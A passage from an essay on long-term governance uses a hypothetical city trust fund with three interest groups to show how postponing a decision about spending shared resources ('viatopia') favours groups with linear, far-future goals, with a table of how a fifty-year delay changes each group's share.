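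### When the shared goods run out

The three groups agree on goods that are useful for almost any goal, such as health, wealth and safety, but this agreement may not last. Suppose the trustees can invest in the city's schools, hospitals and flood defences. While the city is poor, every pound they invest produces £3 to spend later. All three groups support this, since more money will help each of them. If the return falls as the city gets richer, until a pound produces only 90p, all three groups will want to stop investing and spend the money, but on different things.

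By then, the groups will have far more resources to argue over. If their goals are satiable, meaning a limited amount of resources can fully meet them, this may make agreement easier, as in Drexler's Paretotopia. If their goals are linear, meaning each extra unit of resources matters as much as the last, they have only delayed the conflict, and the winner will control a much larger fund. Years of cooperation on hospitals would therefore be weak evidence that the groups could agree on what to do with a galaxy.

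Defenders of viatopia can reply that delay is valuable because the groups will know more about what each use of the fund involves by the time they have to choose. Some may have changed their minds, and others may have found trades that nobody has thought of yet. If the trustees force a decision now, they give up these possibilities and risk spending the fund on a mistake.

However, waiting affects some goals much more than others. Bostrom and colleagues point out that people who care about their own long-term survival, or their family's, may want superintelligent AI soon enough to extend their lives. These people could die during a century of careful reflection, but that delay may hardly matter to someone whose main concern is what happens over millions of years.

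The fund faces a milder version of this problem. Suppose the trustees postpone the decision for fifty years while the fund grows by 2 per cent a year, to 2.7 times its present size. Only a fifth of today's residents will still be alive. The price of land rises by 3 per cent a year, to 4.4 times today's price, while the cost of space travel falls by four fifths. If each group would get the same share of the fund either way, and values money by what it buys, the delay changes the value of that share as follows:

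| | Value if they decide now | Value if they decide in 50 years |
|---|---|---|
| Households who care only about today's residents | 1 | 0.5 |
| Conservationists | 1 | 0.6 |
| Expansionists | 1 | 13.5 |

In this example, a charter that only postpones the decision is very good for the expansionists and bad for everyone else. The trustees could compensate the others by paying the households a yearly dividend and buying the most threatened parts of the moor now. But every payment leaves less for the expansionists. The trustees would therefore have to weigh the groups' goals against one another now to decide how much each group should get for waiting.
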